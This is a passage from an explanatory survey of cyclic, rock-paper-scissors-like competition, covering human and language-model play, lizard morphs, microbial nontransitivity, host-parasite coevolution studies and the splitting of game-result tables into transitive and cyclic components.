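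The experimenters varied the stability of the game without changing its equilibrium, which is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper a quarter and scissors half. Wins and losses were not all the same size, so the product of the three gains from winning replaces *w* in the comparison, and the product of the three losses replaces *l*. The averages below come from periods in which students could change their mixtures instantly at any time.

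| | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains from winning, relative to a tie** | 60, 60, 30 | 12, 12, 6 |
| **Costs of losing, relative to a tie** | 12, 12, 6 | 60, 60, 30 |
| **Equilibrium shares of rock, paper, scissors** | 25%, 25%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| **Observed average shares** | 22.6%, 26.9%, 50.4% | 24.7%, 31.8%, 43.5% |
| **Equilibrium payoff** | 48 | 48 |
| **Observed average payoff** | 47.59 | 49.82 |

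The groups circled in both games when they could adjust continuously. The cycles were larger in the unstable game, as predicted. In another version of the unstable game, the experimenters reversed which moves beat which, and the groups circled in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the cycles came from the payoffs rather than from a habit of moving around the screen in one direction.

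The cycles in the stable game shrank, but they did not die out as they should have. In later periods, the distance between the groups' sets of shares and the equilibrium set was still about 0.1. Cason and his co-authors suggest that large adjustments may be responsible, since their analysis shows that cycles can persist in the stable game if players move too far at each step.

The unstable game also shows that average play need not converge to equilibrium when a game is not zero-sum. If the group always moves towards its current best response, play approaches a triangular cycle named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 gave the first example of learning that fails to converge. Average play along this triangle is 24 percent rock, 31 percent paper and 45 percent scissors, which is closer than the equilibrium to what the students played. Students earned less than the 51.1 predicted for the triangle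 but more than the equilibrium payoff of 48, so circling did not hurt the group as a whole.

Cason and his co-authors found significant cycles in the unstable game but not in the stable one when students could change their choices only once every nine seconds, all at the same time. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects what it describes as two mathematical mistakes in the method of counting cycles, and reports significant cycles in all the conditions with simultaneous choices, including those with the stable game.

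### Win-stay, lose-shift

In a larger experiment, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) found evidence that people also circle when they choose in separate rounds (*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*). They divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds with random pairings, and after each round players learned only their own payoff and the two moves in their own match. The payoff was 1 for a tie, 0 for a loss, and 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 for a win, depending on the group. The payoff for a loss was therefore always 1 lower than for a tie, and the game was unstable if the payoff for a win was less than 2 and stable if it was more.

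The students' average play was close to the equilibrium, with 36 percent rock, 33 percent paper and 32 percent scissors, but the groups tended to drift from a slight excess of rock to one of paper, then scissors, then rock again. The drift was noisy and slow. Its average speed ranged from 0.018 cycles per round when a win paid 100 to 0.031 when it paid 1.1 or 4, or roughly one cycle every 32 to 56 rounds. The speed was significantly above zero at all five payoffs, did not vary significantly between them, and did not fall in the second half of the session. The replicator equation does not predict lasting cycles in the stable games, so some other mechanism must have sustained them.

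Wang, Xu and Zhou found a likely cause in how players responded to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their move. In the groups where a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one, for example switching from rock to scissors after losing to paper. A model with only these response probabilities, measured in the experiment, predicted average speeds of 0.017 to 0.035 cycles per round, close to the observed ones. A model in which players' choices depended only on their own last move, not on whether it had won, predicted almost no cycling.

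*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) explains that a group can circle even if no player follows a cyclic plan or prefers one switch over the other, as long as players' chance of repeating a move depends on whether they just won, tied or lost. If rock is common, paper players often win and stay with paper, while scissors players often lose and leave scissors. Paper therefore gains on scissors, even if everyone who switches picks at random between the other two moves.

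### Language models as players

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people from an earlier experiment with four language models, all since superseded: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the smaller, open-source GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots. Some bots followed a fixed pattern, such as countering the opponent's last move, but departed from it on 10 percent of moves. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and countered the predicted next move.

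The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed bots, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on. People and models generally did worse against the bots that adapted.

The researchers then used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The program for humans kept a simple tally of the opponent's past moves, as fictitious play does. The programs for the Gemini models tracked which move the opponent tended to make after which, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. None of the programs allowed for an opponent who was also predicting the player. This fits the players' difficulty with adaptive bots, although a program can predict a player's behaviour well without working the way the player does.

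In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six older models play one another for 50 rounds per pairing, in a version of the game with unequal payoffs. The next move depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 model runs, compared with 36 of 90 human players. The models were less flexible than people. They beat a bot that repeated its move after a win and switched to the move that beats its own after a loss, but they lost to a bot that repeated its move after a loss and switched to the move its own beats after a win. People beat this second bot comfortably. Dependence on the last result drives the cycles in the model of Wang, Xu and Zhou, but Zheng, Zhou and Wang studied their models in pairs and did not test whether a larger group would circle.

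## Lizards, bacteria and yeast in which no type stays on top

Biologists have reported cycles like those of the replicator equation in one species of lizard, and have found or built nontransitive sets of microbes in the laboratory. In these cases, one type beats another if it gains offspring at the other's expense, even if they never fight.

### Three kinds of male

Male side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*) in California come in three forms, or morphs, that differ in throat colour. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males have no territory, but they look like receptive females and sneak onto other males' territories to mate. Orange males take females from blue males but cannot guard them all, so yellow males get in. Blue males have fewer females to guard and keep most yellow males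 out.

For *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in Merced County from 1990 to 1995. They mapped home ranges and counted the females each male had to himself, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped with those of several males. They estimated how this total changed with each additional neighbour of a given colour.

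| Relation | Estimated effect of each additional neighbour |
|---|---|
| **Orange beats blue** | A blue male lost sole access to 0.11 females per orange neighbour (1992). An orange male gained sole access to 1.10 females per blue neighbour (1993). |
| **Yellow beats orange** | A yellow male gained sole access to 0.23 females and a share worth 0.54 more per orange neighbour (1992). An orange male lost a share worth 0.55 females per yellow neighbour (1995). |
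| **Blue beats yellow** | A blue male gained a share worth 0.25 females per yellow neighbour. |

Each morph thus does well when the one it beats is common and badly when the one that beats it is common. This is frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's success changes with how common it and its rivals are. The population changed in the order these effects imply. Blue males were most frequent in 1991, orange in 1992 and yellow in 1993 and 1994, and by 1995 blue was frequent again. One cycle on one outcrop would be weak evidence by itself, but the neighbour effects strengthen it by showing which morph was gaining at the expense of which.

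### Two gene variants for three colours

Sinervo and Lively estimated that inheritance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in throat colour. For decades, researchers modelled the three morphs as produced by three variants, or alleles, of a single gene, but Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two alleles.

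The genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue male lizards clearly differed in one region, next to a gene called SPR. The enzyme it encodes helps make both pigments and neurotransmitters, so a single gene might influence both colour and behaviour. The region comes in two versions, O and B. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of B. The three exceptions may be recording errors, since every blue male with a photograph on file had a copy of B.

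Yellow males had no version of their own. Of the 20 tested, 16 carried a B, like blue males. The other four were unusually small and may have been passing through a yellow stage. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with a B turns blue if he wins a territory and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks. This would be plasticity, in which one set of genes produces different forms in different circumstances. Earlier observers had seen yellow males turn permanently blue late in the season, usually when a territory became free. The proposal also fits 14 years of field surveys, in which blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years, and orange males in other years. Three separate alleles should instead have produced a weak negative correlation between every pair of colours.

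The explanation for why some males become blue and others yellow is still a hypothesis. According to The New York Times (2026), males do not develop their colours in captivity, which has prevented controlled genetic experiments. The earlier figure of 96 percent is also hard to reconcile with the idea that colour depends on winning a territory.

The discovery changes the model of the cycle, because blue and yellow no longer compete as separate lineages. Selection can only change the balance between orange males and the rest, while circumstances determine which of the rest become blue or yellow. If the payoffs were those of ordinary rock-paper-scissors and a fixed fraction *y* of the non-orange males were yellow, orange males would average 1 − 2*y* more than the others, however common orange was. Orange would take over if *y* were below one half and die out if it were above. Orange can therefore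 coexist with the others only if the payoffs are different or *y* changes with the number of orange males. For example, orange is held back if more males turn yellow when it is common, and can recover if more turn blue when it is rare.

Corl and colleagues ran simulations with payoffs estimated from field data on territories and paternity. Both alleles survived when the fraction of yellow males was fixed at any of a wide range of values, but the O allele came to dominate when there were too few yellow males. Only some versions of the model cycled. In one that did, males adjusted to the current number of orange rivals but turned blue somewhat too often, and the cycle took six generations. Because these lizards mature in a year, that is much closer to the roughly five-year cycle in the field than the 44 generations of the three-allele model.

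Plasticity also made the simulated system less likely to collapse by chance. In populations of 100 lizards followed for 1,000 generations, the three-allele model lost an allele in 91 percent of trials. The two-allele model did so in 3 percent of trials when 40 percent of males with a B allele turned yellow, and in none when the males adjusted that fraction optimally.

Plasticity may explain how such a game could start. If a paper mutant appears in a population that plays only rock, paper will replace rock before scissors has had time to evolve. A species that already produces two strategies from the same genes needs only one mutation to add the third.

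### A newcomer among wall lizards

The common wall lizard of Europe (*Podarcis muralis*) also has three throat colours, white, yellow and orange, which have coexisted for millions of years. Uller, Feiner and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, found that a new form of the species, which they nicknamed the "Hulk", is eliminating yellow and orange throats as it spreads. It is large, aggressive, patterned in green and black, and always white-throated. It arose near present-day Rome and, according to Scimex's *Italy’s wall lizards are losing their colours thanks to a ‘Hulk’ newcomer*, has spread almost to the French border. Lund University's *“Hulk lizard” knocks out ancient colour palette* describes data from more than 10,000 lizards in about 240 populations.

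Uller and his co-authors conclude that the green-and-black newcomer's aggression upset the social interactions that had kept the throat colours in balance. This cause is an inference, although the disappearance of the colours is well documented. The Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026) explains that the genetic data do not support another possible explanation, that the gene variants for white throats spread only because they sit next to those for the green-and-black pattern. Other lineages that acquired the pattern by interbreeding have also lost their yellow and orange throats.

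The old balance need not have been a game of rock-paper-scissors. Uller and his co-authors describe negative frequency dependence, in which each type does better when it is rare. This can keep three colours in a population even if they do not beat one another in a cycle. Biologists had often assumed that the wall lizard's colours marked different mating strategies, as in the side-blotched lizard. Abalos, Pérez i de Lanuza and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*, tested this over five breeding seasons in the Pyrenees and in ten experimental enclosures. They found that the colours did not differ in use of space, or in social behaviour or reproductive success in the enclosures. However, they stocked the enclosures with equal numbers of each colour, so they could not test whether a colour does better when it is rare.

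Whatever maintained the three colours did not protect them from a new competitor. A new competitor could also disrupt a rock-paper-scissors cycle, which lasts only while no type beats all the others.

### Bacteria that coexist on a plate but not in a flask

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues published an experiment with three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The first produces a toxin, colicin, and is immune to it. The second is sensitive to the toxin, so the producer kills it. The third is resistant, but the mutations that cause resistance typically alter proteins that cells also use to take up nutrients, so it grows more slowly than the sensitive strain. It still grows faster than the producer, because making the toxin slows the producer's growth. Each strain therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other. In one-day contests in liquid, the resistant strain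 doubled 0.59 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.9 times as often as the producer.

Kerr's team grew all three strains together in three environments for a week, or about 66 generations. In shaken flasks, every cell could meet every other. On static plates, the bacteria grew in patches. Each day the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and the velvet onto a fresh plate, which preserved the pattern of patches. On mixed plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

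All three strains stayed abundant on the static plates. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain and then the producer fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. The mixed plates are an important control because they show that a solid surface is not enough for coexistence unless the neighbourhoods stay intact.

Mixing prevents coexistence because it eliminates the sensitive strain first. In a flask, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere. With no sensitive cells left to hold it back, the resistant strain then outgrows the producer. On a static plate, killing happens only where patches meet. Photographs showed producers advancing into sensitive patches and resistant cells advancing into producer patches. They could not show sensitive cells advancing into resistant patches, because the two strains grow equally densely. The team inferred this third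 advance because the sensitive strain did not steadily decline. In the team's computer simulations, coexistence also required local interaction, and it could still fail if toxin production or resistance reduced fitness too much or too little.

How far individuals move therefore matters as well as who beats whom. In *Biodiversity in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games*, Weidl, Cremer and Frey credit Tobias Reichenbach, Mauro Mobilia and Erwin Frey with the theoretical result that the bacteria's mobility is crucial to whether coexistence is stable. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less settled. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reports that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley found signs of a similar dynamic among *E. coli* in the intestines of mice, but that other researchers were not convinced.

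Cyclic competition can also favour weaker types. If rock becomes better at eliminating scissors, it removes the only type that keeps paper in check, and the extra paper eliminates more rock. A less aggressive rock may therefore be less likely to die out, an effect called "survival of the weakest". *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* points out that when both kinds of rock are present, the aggressive kind may also outcompete the restrained kind, so restraint can help rocks as a group and still become rarer among them. Limited movement can help restraint to evolve, because each patch of rock then depends more on its neighbours.

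### Yeast that lose to their ancestors

The lizards and bacteria compete with rivals living at the same time, but Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found nontransitivity between a yeast and its own ancestors. They took frozen samples from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of an evolving population and set the strains against each other. The intermediate strain beat the early one by 3.8 percent, and the late strain beat the intermediate one by 1.2 percent. If these gains added up, the late strain should have beaten the early one by about 5 percent, but it often lost.

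The cause was a virus that lives inside the yeast cells and passes from parent to offspring. It carries the code for a toxin that kills other yeast and for immunity to that toxin. The early strain had both. The intermediate strain had stopped making the toxin but was still immune, so the early strain could not poison it. The late strain had lost the immunity too, which did no harm against the intermediate strain because that strain made no toxin, but the early strain's toxin could now kill it. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the early strain, the late strain beat it by 4.3 percent whatever their starting proportions. The late strain had therefore kept its genetic improvements, and the toxin had been cancelling out their benefit.

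The yeast lost its toxin because mutant viruses that didn't make it outcompeted the original virus inside the cells. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, suggest instead that the toxin disappeared because it was useless against immune competitors. But when Buskirk and colleagues put the intermediate strain's virus into the early yeast, it had no significant effect on how well the cells competed, so saving the resources needed to make the toxin doesn't explain its loss. They also created cells containing both the original virus and a mutant that made no toxin, and grew them through repeated bottlenecks of a single cell, which minimized competition between cells. Every line still lost the ability to kill. Buskirk and colleagues suspect that immunity disappeared in the same way, once there was no toxin to kill cells that lacked it.

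Selection thus acted on the yeast and the virus at the same time, and changes that helped the virus eventually left the yeast vulnerable to an earlier competitor. The first step was common, with about half of 142 populations losing some or all of their killing ability. About a tenth lost both killing and immunity.

The result is a cycle of dominance, but the population did not cycle. The early strain was gone by generation 1,000 and came back only because the researchers thawed it. Its advantage also depended on numbers, since more early cells make more toxin. The late strain won if it started out common enough. This is positive frequency dependence, which favours whichever type is already common and so tends to eliminate the rarer one.

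### Fitness that does not add up

Less dramatic departures from a simple ranking seem to be widespread. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, studied five beneficial mutations from the early generations of a long-running *E. coli* experiment. They built strains with one or two of the mutations and competed them against each other and the ancestor, starting one strain at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 percent of the mixture. A strain's advantage depended on its frequency in about 80 percent of the pairs, and usually shrank as the strain became more common. In two pairs the advantage became a disadvantage when the strain was common, so the two strains might coexist indefinitely.

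Part of the explanation is simple. The bacteria get a fixed supply of glucose each day, and a faster-growing strain gains ground only while the glucose lasts. Over one day its gain is

*s* = *T*(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two growth rates and *T* is the time until the glucose runs out. *T* is inversely proportional to the growth rate of whichever strain is in the majority. If one strain grows 10 percent faster than the other, the food runs out about 9 percent sooner when that strain dominates, and its gain is about 9 percent smaller. This mechanism can shrink an advantage but never reverse it, so the two pairs with a change of sign must involve some other interaction.

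Ascensao and colleagues also report "non-transitivity", but in a weaker sense than a cycle. They predicted the result between two strains from the difference in their advantages over a common opponent, and counted any significant deviation as non-transitive. If A beats C by 5 points and B beats C by 2, A should beat B by 3. A win by 1 point would count as non-transitive, even though A still beats B and both still beat C. This violates the strict definition of transitivity that Balduzzi and colleagues use, in which payoffs are differences between ratings, but a ranking would still predict every winner. The same is true of the glucose model, where gains do not add up exactly but the faster-growing strain always wins. In the yeast, the deviation was large enough to change the winner.

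Biologists disagree about how common full cycles are. Greig and Ono call circular interactions common both within and between species, whereas Corl and colleagues say that examples of rock-paper-scissors dynamics outside the side-blotched lizard remain rare. They may be counting different things. Sinervo and Lively saw the lizards cycle through their types. The yeast strains form a circle of pairwise wins, but nobody has seen a yeast population cycle through them.

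## How to tell a cycle from an arms race in hosts and parasites

Unlike lizard morphs and yeast strains, which compete within one species, hosts and parasites are separate populations that adapt to each other, and what helps one usually harms the other. They have become the main subjects of research on Red Queen dynamics. In a few cases, researchers can revive old samples and test them against later opponents.

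### Van Valen and the meanings of "Red Queen"

The term "Red Queen" goes back to the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. In 1973 he announced a "new evolutionary law" in his own journal, using data on how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*). Under his law of constant extinction, a group's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has already existed. If species became better adapted with time, older groups should have been less likely to die out. According to *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022), Van Valen explained this by proposing that species evolve in response to one another within ecological networks. Each adaptation in one species meets a counter-adaptation in another, so all of them keep evolving and none becomes safer on average.

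Critics have questioned the fossil evidence, as Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) note in *Running with the Red Queen*, but the idea that rivals can keep each other evolving in an unchanging environment has been very influential. The meaning of its name, the Red Queen, has also changed. Many biologists now connect it with the evolution of sex, because sexual reproduction produces rare types that parasites are not yet adapted to. Others use it for any continual coevolution. According to *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, biologists first used the name for arms races and only later applied it to oscillations as well. Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, use "Red Queen" for oscillations alone and contrast it with arms races. Here the term covers both.

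### Cycles, sweeps and chases

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes: fluctuating selection, escalation and chase.

Fluctuating selection is easiest to see with two types on each side. Suppose that parasite *a* can infect only host A, and parasite *b* only host B. If most hosts are A, parasite *a* has many hosts to infect and spreads. The rare B hosts escape most infections, leave more offspring and become common. Parasite *b* then spreads, the now-rare A hosts gain the advantage, and the cycle repeats. This is a game of matching pennies, with the parasite trying to match, and the replicator equation produces the same kind of loop as in rock-paper-scissors. Dominance is also circular, since *a* beats A, A escapes *b*, *b* beats B, and B escapes *a*.

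In an arms race, a mutation that protects hosts against all existing parasites spreads through the host population. A parasite mutation that overcomes the defence then spreads through the parasites, and the process repeats. Biologists call each such takeover a selective sweep. The thick fruit walls of Japanese camellias and the long snouts of the weevils that bore into them probably evolved in such an arms race. Sweeps remove genetic variety, whereas the fluctuating selection in a cycle preserves it.

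A chase occurs when hosts can change in many directions. The parasite has to match the host rather than exceed it, but the host escapes by evolving a new type instead of returning to an old one. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of lodgepole pines and the crossbills that eat their seeds. The shape of the cones differs from place to place, and the shape of the birds' bills differs accordingly.

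Whether an arms race can turn into a cycle depends largely on how much fitness hosts lose by being resistant. Råberg and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which infection halves a host's fitness, resistance lowers it by 5 percent, and the ability to infect resistant hosts lowers a parasite's fitness by 10 percent. Suppose every host meets a parasite. While most parasites lack this ability, resistant hosts have a fitness of 0.95 and susceptible hosts 0.5, so resistance spreads. That favours parasites with the ability. Once they are common, they infect both kinds of host, and resistant hosts do slightly worse than susceptible ones (0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, compared with 0.5). Susceptible hosts then become common again, followed by parasites that can infect only them, which avoid the 10 percent loss.

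Without costs, the last two steps never happen, because resistance never harms a host, the extra ability never harms a parasite, and both stay until the next mutation. In the example with hosts A and B, the cost of resisting one parasite is being open to the other. Costs do not always produce a cycle. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, point out that rising costs can also stop escalation, leaving one type or a stable mixture of types on each side.

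### Opponents from the past and the future

The obvious way to find a cycle is to observe it directly. In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively followed clones of a New Zealand snail and its parasitic worms for five years, and found evidence that rare clones had an advantage and that selection acted with a delay. But even five years is a short time for a cycle. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* (Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen, 2020) reports that nobody has been able to observe more than a few successive oscillations, because the laboratory work is so demanding.

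A time-shift test needs samples from different dates instead of continuous observation. Researchers expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. Comparing only contemporaries can be misleading, because the infection rate stays level if both sides improve at the same rate. The test works for any competitor that can be stored and revived, including game-playing programs.

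Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, work out what to expect from a simple cycle with two types on each side. If the frequencies of the types rise and fall in smooth waves that take *T* generations, and the parasites trail the hosts by *L* generations, then parasites from *D* generations after the hosts will infect an average share of

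1/2 + *k* cos(2π(*D* − *L*)/*T*),

where *k* depends on the size of the swings. Parasites are therefore best at infecting hosts from *L* generations before their own time. In the invented results below, the first row follows this formula with *T* = 40, *L* = 10 and *k* = 0.2. The other rows show typical shapes for an arms race and a chase. A negative number means that the parasites lived before the hosts.

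| Percentage of hosts infected, by date of parasites (generations) | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluctuating selection** | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| **Arms race** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| **Chase** | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

All three rows are identical between −10 and +10, so a test over that span could not tell them apart. A test with parasites from further in the future can identify the arms race, because parasites keep improving only in the arms race. Telling the cycle from the chase requires parasites from further in the past, because in the cycle the hosts have returned to types that those parasites could infect.

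### Water fleas revived from pond sediment

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues ran the best-known test outside the laboratory, reported in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007). The water flea *Daphnia magna* and the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, which stops it reproducing, both leave dormant stages in mud. The team took two sediment cores from a pond in Belgium and cut them into layers two centimetres thick, each covering two to four years. The oldest was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the old eggs, revived the parasites, and exposed the water fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

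Past parasites infected 55 percent of hosts on average, contemporary parasites 65 percent and future parasites 57 percent. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and than future ones in 11. The effect was clearest in the first core, where the researchers had three parasite samples per layer. In the second core, they had only one per layer and found no significant overall effect of the time shift.

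An arms race would have made future parasites the most infectious. Fluctuating selection fits better, but in its simplest version parasites from slightly in the future are also the most infectious, because parasites lag behind their hosts. Decaestecker and colleagues attribute the peak in infectivity among contemporary parasites to the pooling of generations, since one sediment layer may contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In their simulations, parasites from the near future were the most infectious when each sample came from a single generation, but contemporary parasites were the most infectious when samples covered about 11 generations.

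Gandon and colleagues disagree about the reason. In the simulations, thicker layers also meant longer gaps between samples. Their formula separates the two effects and shows that pooling only flattens the curve, while the gap determines which of the three points is highest. For the present to be highest, the parasites' lag behind the hosts (*L*) must be less than a quarter of the cycle (*T*), and the gap must be between 2*L* and *T* − 2*L*. With a cycle of 40 generations and a lag of 5, for example, gaps between 10 and 30 generations would work. Gandon and colleagues infer that the parasites have some evolutionary advantage over the water fleas, such as stronger selection or more genetic variation.

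Three points are still too few to show a full cycle. A chase could produce the same peak, because parasites would be adapted to the hosts of their own time whether or not old types came back. Infectivity that fell and then rose again across several layers would be stronger evidence of a cycle.

The sediment also contained signs of escalation. The share of hosts that contemporary parasites infected showed no trend over the decades, but the parasites came to produce more spores and harm their hosts' fertility more. Infectivity and virulence probably depend on different genes, so they can evolve in different ways in the same pond.

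### An arms race that slowed down

Laboratory work on coevolution mostly uses bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. In early experiments, mainly with *E. coli*, the arms race was usually short. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that it stopped after 0.5 to 1.5 rounds of defence and counter-defence, when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome.

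In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey found a longer arms race between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called phi-2. They regularly moved the populations to fresh medium, froze samples, and later tested bacteria against phages from other dates. Phages from later dates than the bacteria infected more of them than contemporary phages did, and phages from earlier dates infected fewer. Gandon and colleagues point out that this trend held over intervals of tens of transfers (ten transfers are roughly 70 bacterial generations), so it was better evidence for an arms race than a test over a few generations would have been.

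Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, let the same two species coevolve for longer and found that the arms race slowed, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. In both the bacteria and the phages, types that differed in which opponents they could resist or infect kept replacing one another, but overall resistance and infectivity levelled off.

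*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* gives a good reason to doubt that the bacteria and phages had run out of useful mutations. Some of the populations contained phages that could infect every host and bacteria that could resist every phage. These generalists did not take over, probably because being a generalist became increasingly disadvantageous.

Other experiments with these species support the idea that coevolution depends partly on how much resistance reduces bacterial fitness. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, Brockhurst and colleagues report that coevolution follows fluctuating selection from the start. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that adding nutrients shifted coevolution towards an arms race. Stirring the soil has a similar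 effect, probably by making bacteria and phages meet more often, so the loss of fitness is not the only influence.

### Phages on horse chestnut leaves

Britt Koskella has tested whether bacteria and phages behave the same way in nature, using horse chestnut trees in an English park. In one study, phages collected in September were best at infecting bacteria from slightly earlier in the season and did worse on bacteria from further back, as fluctuating selection predicts for parasites that trail their hosts. This peak appeared only with bacteria from the same tree.

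For the reverse test, Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, exposed 737 bacterial isolates from September to 32 phage samples, one from each of eight trees in each month from June to September. The September phages infected an average of 45 isolates, and the earlier ones about 6. The bacteria resisted phages from all three earlier months, whichever tree the phages came from, and their resistance did not decline towards the oldest samples, which is the pattern of an arms race. Phages from June and July infected about 45 of 603 bacterial isolates from July, so those early samples did not simply contain too few phages.

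However, the bacteria did not become more resistant to contemporary phages from their own tree. In July, 90 percent of isolates resisted them, and in September 89 percent did.

Koskella and Parr suggest that phages and bacteria show different patterns because attack is more specific than defence. A phage has to attach to a particular structure on the cell's surface, whereas a bacterium that loses or alters that structure can escape every phage that uses it. But the leaves contained many species of bacteria. If June phages specialized in species that had become rare by September, the September bacteria would seem resistant to them without having evolved any defence.

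The test may also have covered too short a time for the bacteria. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, give a typical generation time of less than an hour for the phages and less than a day for the bacteria, so one summer spans many more generations of phages than of bacteria. A later study, *Multi-year time shift study of bacteria and phage dynamics in the phyllosphere*, extended the test to leaves collected from the same eight trees every year from 2011 to 2014 and confirmed that the difference between phages and bacteria persisted. The short duration of the first test is therefore a less likely explanation, although a cycle lasting many years could still have been missed.

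### Slow cycles and short tests

The same problem affects any apparent arms race. Buckingham and Ashby warn that a slow cycle looks like steady escalation if a test covers only part of it. Laboratory experiments may also favour arms races because, as Råberg and colleagues mention, they tend to be short, start without genetic variation and use rich nutrients. Time-shift tests on water fleas, snails and a plant with a fungal disease have all produced results consistent with fluctuating selection, so Råberg and colleagues conclude that it seems to be the dominant mode in nature. Their conclusion was tentative and based on a few systems, and evidence from the horse chestnut bacteria now counts against it.

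If old samples are unavailable, researchers can test living hosts and parasites against each other in every combination. According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, an arms race produces a hierarchy in which each type's range of infection or resistance includes the ranges of less advanced types. Cycles require the ranking of hosts to depend on the parasite they face. Råberg and colleagues tested nine clones of a single-celled alga against ten clones of its parasite. About three quarters of the variation due to particular pairings came from changes in ranking, which suggests that cycles are possible, but not that they occur.

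The scale of a study can matter as much as its length. Brockhurst and colleagues describe wild flax and a rust fungus in which differences between populations fit an arms race, while short-term changes within populations fit fluctuating selection. Other species can also change the outcome. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, 54 percent of *Ochrobactrum* bacteria grown with only their phage were resistant to the original phage within two weeks. Among those grown with other bacteria and phages as well, only 4 percent were resistant after six weeks.

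Cycles can also end by chance. In simulations by Schenk and colleagues, random births and deaths eventually eliminated one of the types, and this happened sooner when population sizes could change. The cycle could then resume only if mutation or recombination brought the lost type back.

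## Ranking and cycles in chess and other contests

Game-playing programs are easier to store and revive than water fleas, and any version can play any other thousands of times. The results form a much larger version of the rock-paper-scissors table. Researchers can calculate how much of the results a ranking explains and look for cycles in the rest. Records of human games are similar, but with more gaps and noise.

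### Splitting a table of results

Suppose strategy 1 beats strategy 2 in 80 percent of games, 2 beats 3 in 80 percent, and 1 beats 3 in 60 percent. One measure Balduzzi and colleagues use is the chance of winning minus one half. By this measure, 1 beats 2 by 0.3, 2 beats 3 by 0.3, and 1 beats 3 by 0.1.

A strategy's rating is its average margin over all the strategies in the table, counting the match against itself as zero. Strategy 1 has a rating of (0 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or 2/15. Strategy 2 has a rating of (−0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or 0, and strategy 3 has a rating of −2/15. The differences between ratings make up the transitive component, and subtracting them from the margins leaves the cyclic component.

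| | Margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 against 2** | 3/10 | 2/15 | 1/6 |
| **2 against 3** | 3/10 | 2/15 | 1/6 |
| **1 against 3** | 1/10 | 4/15 | −1/6 |

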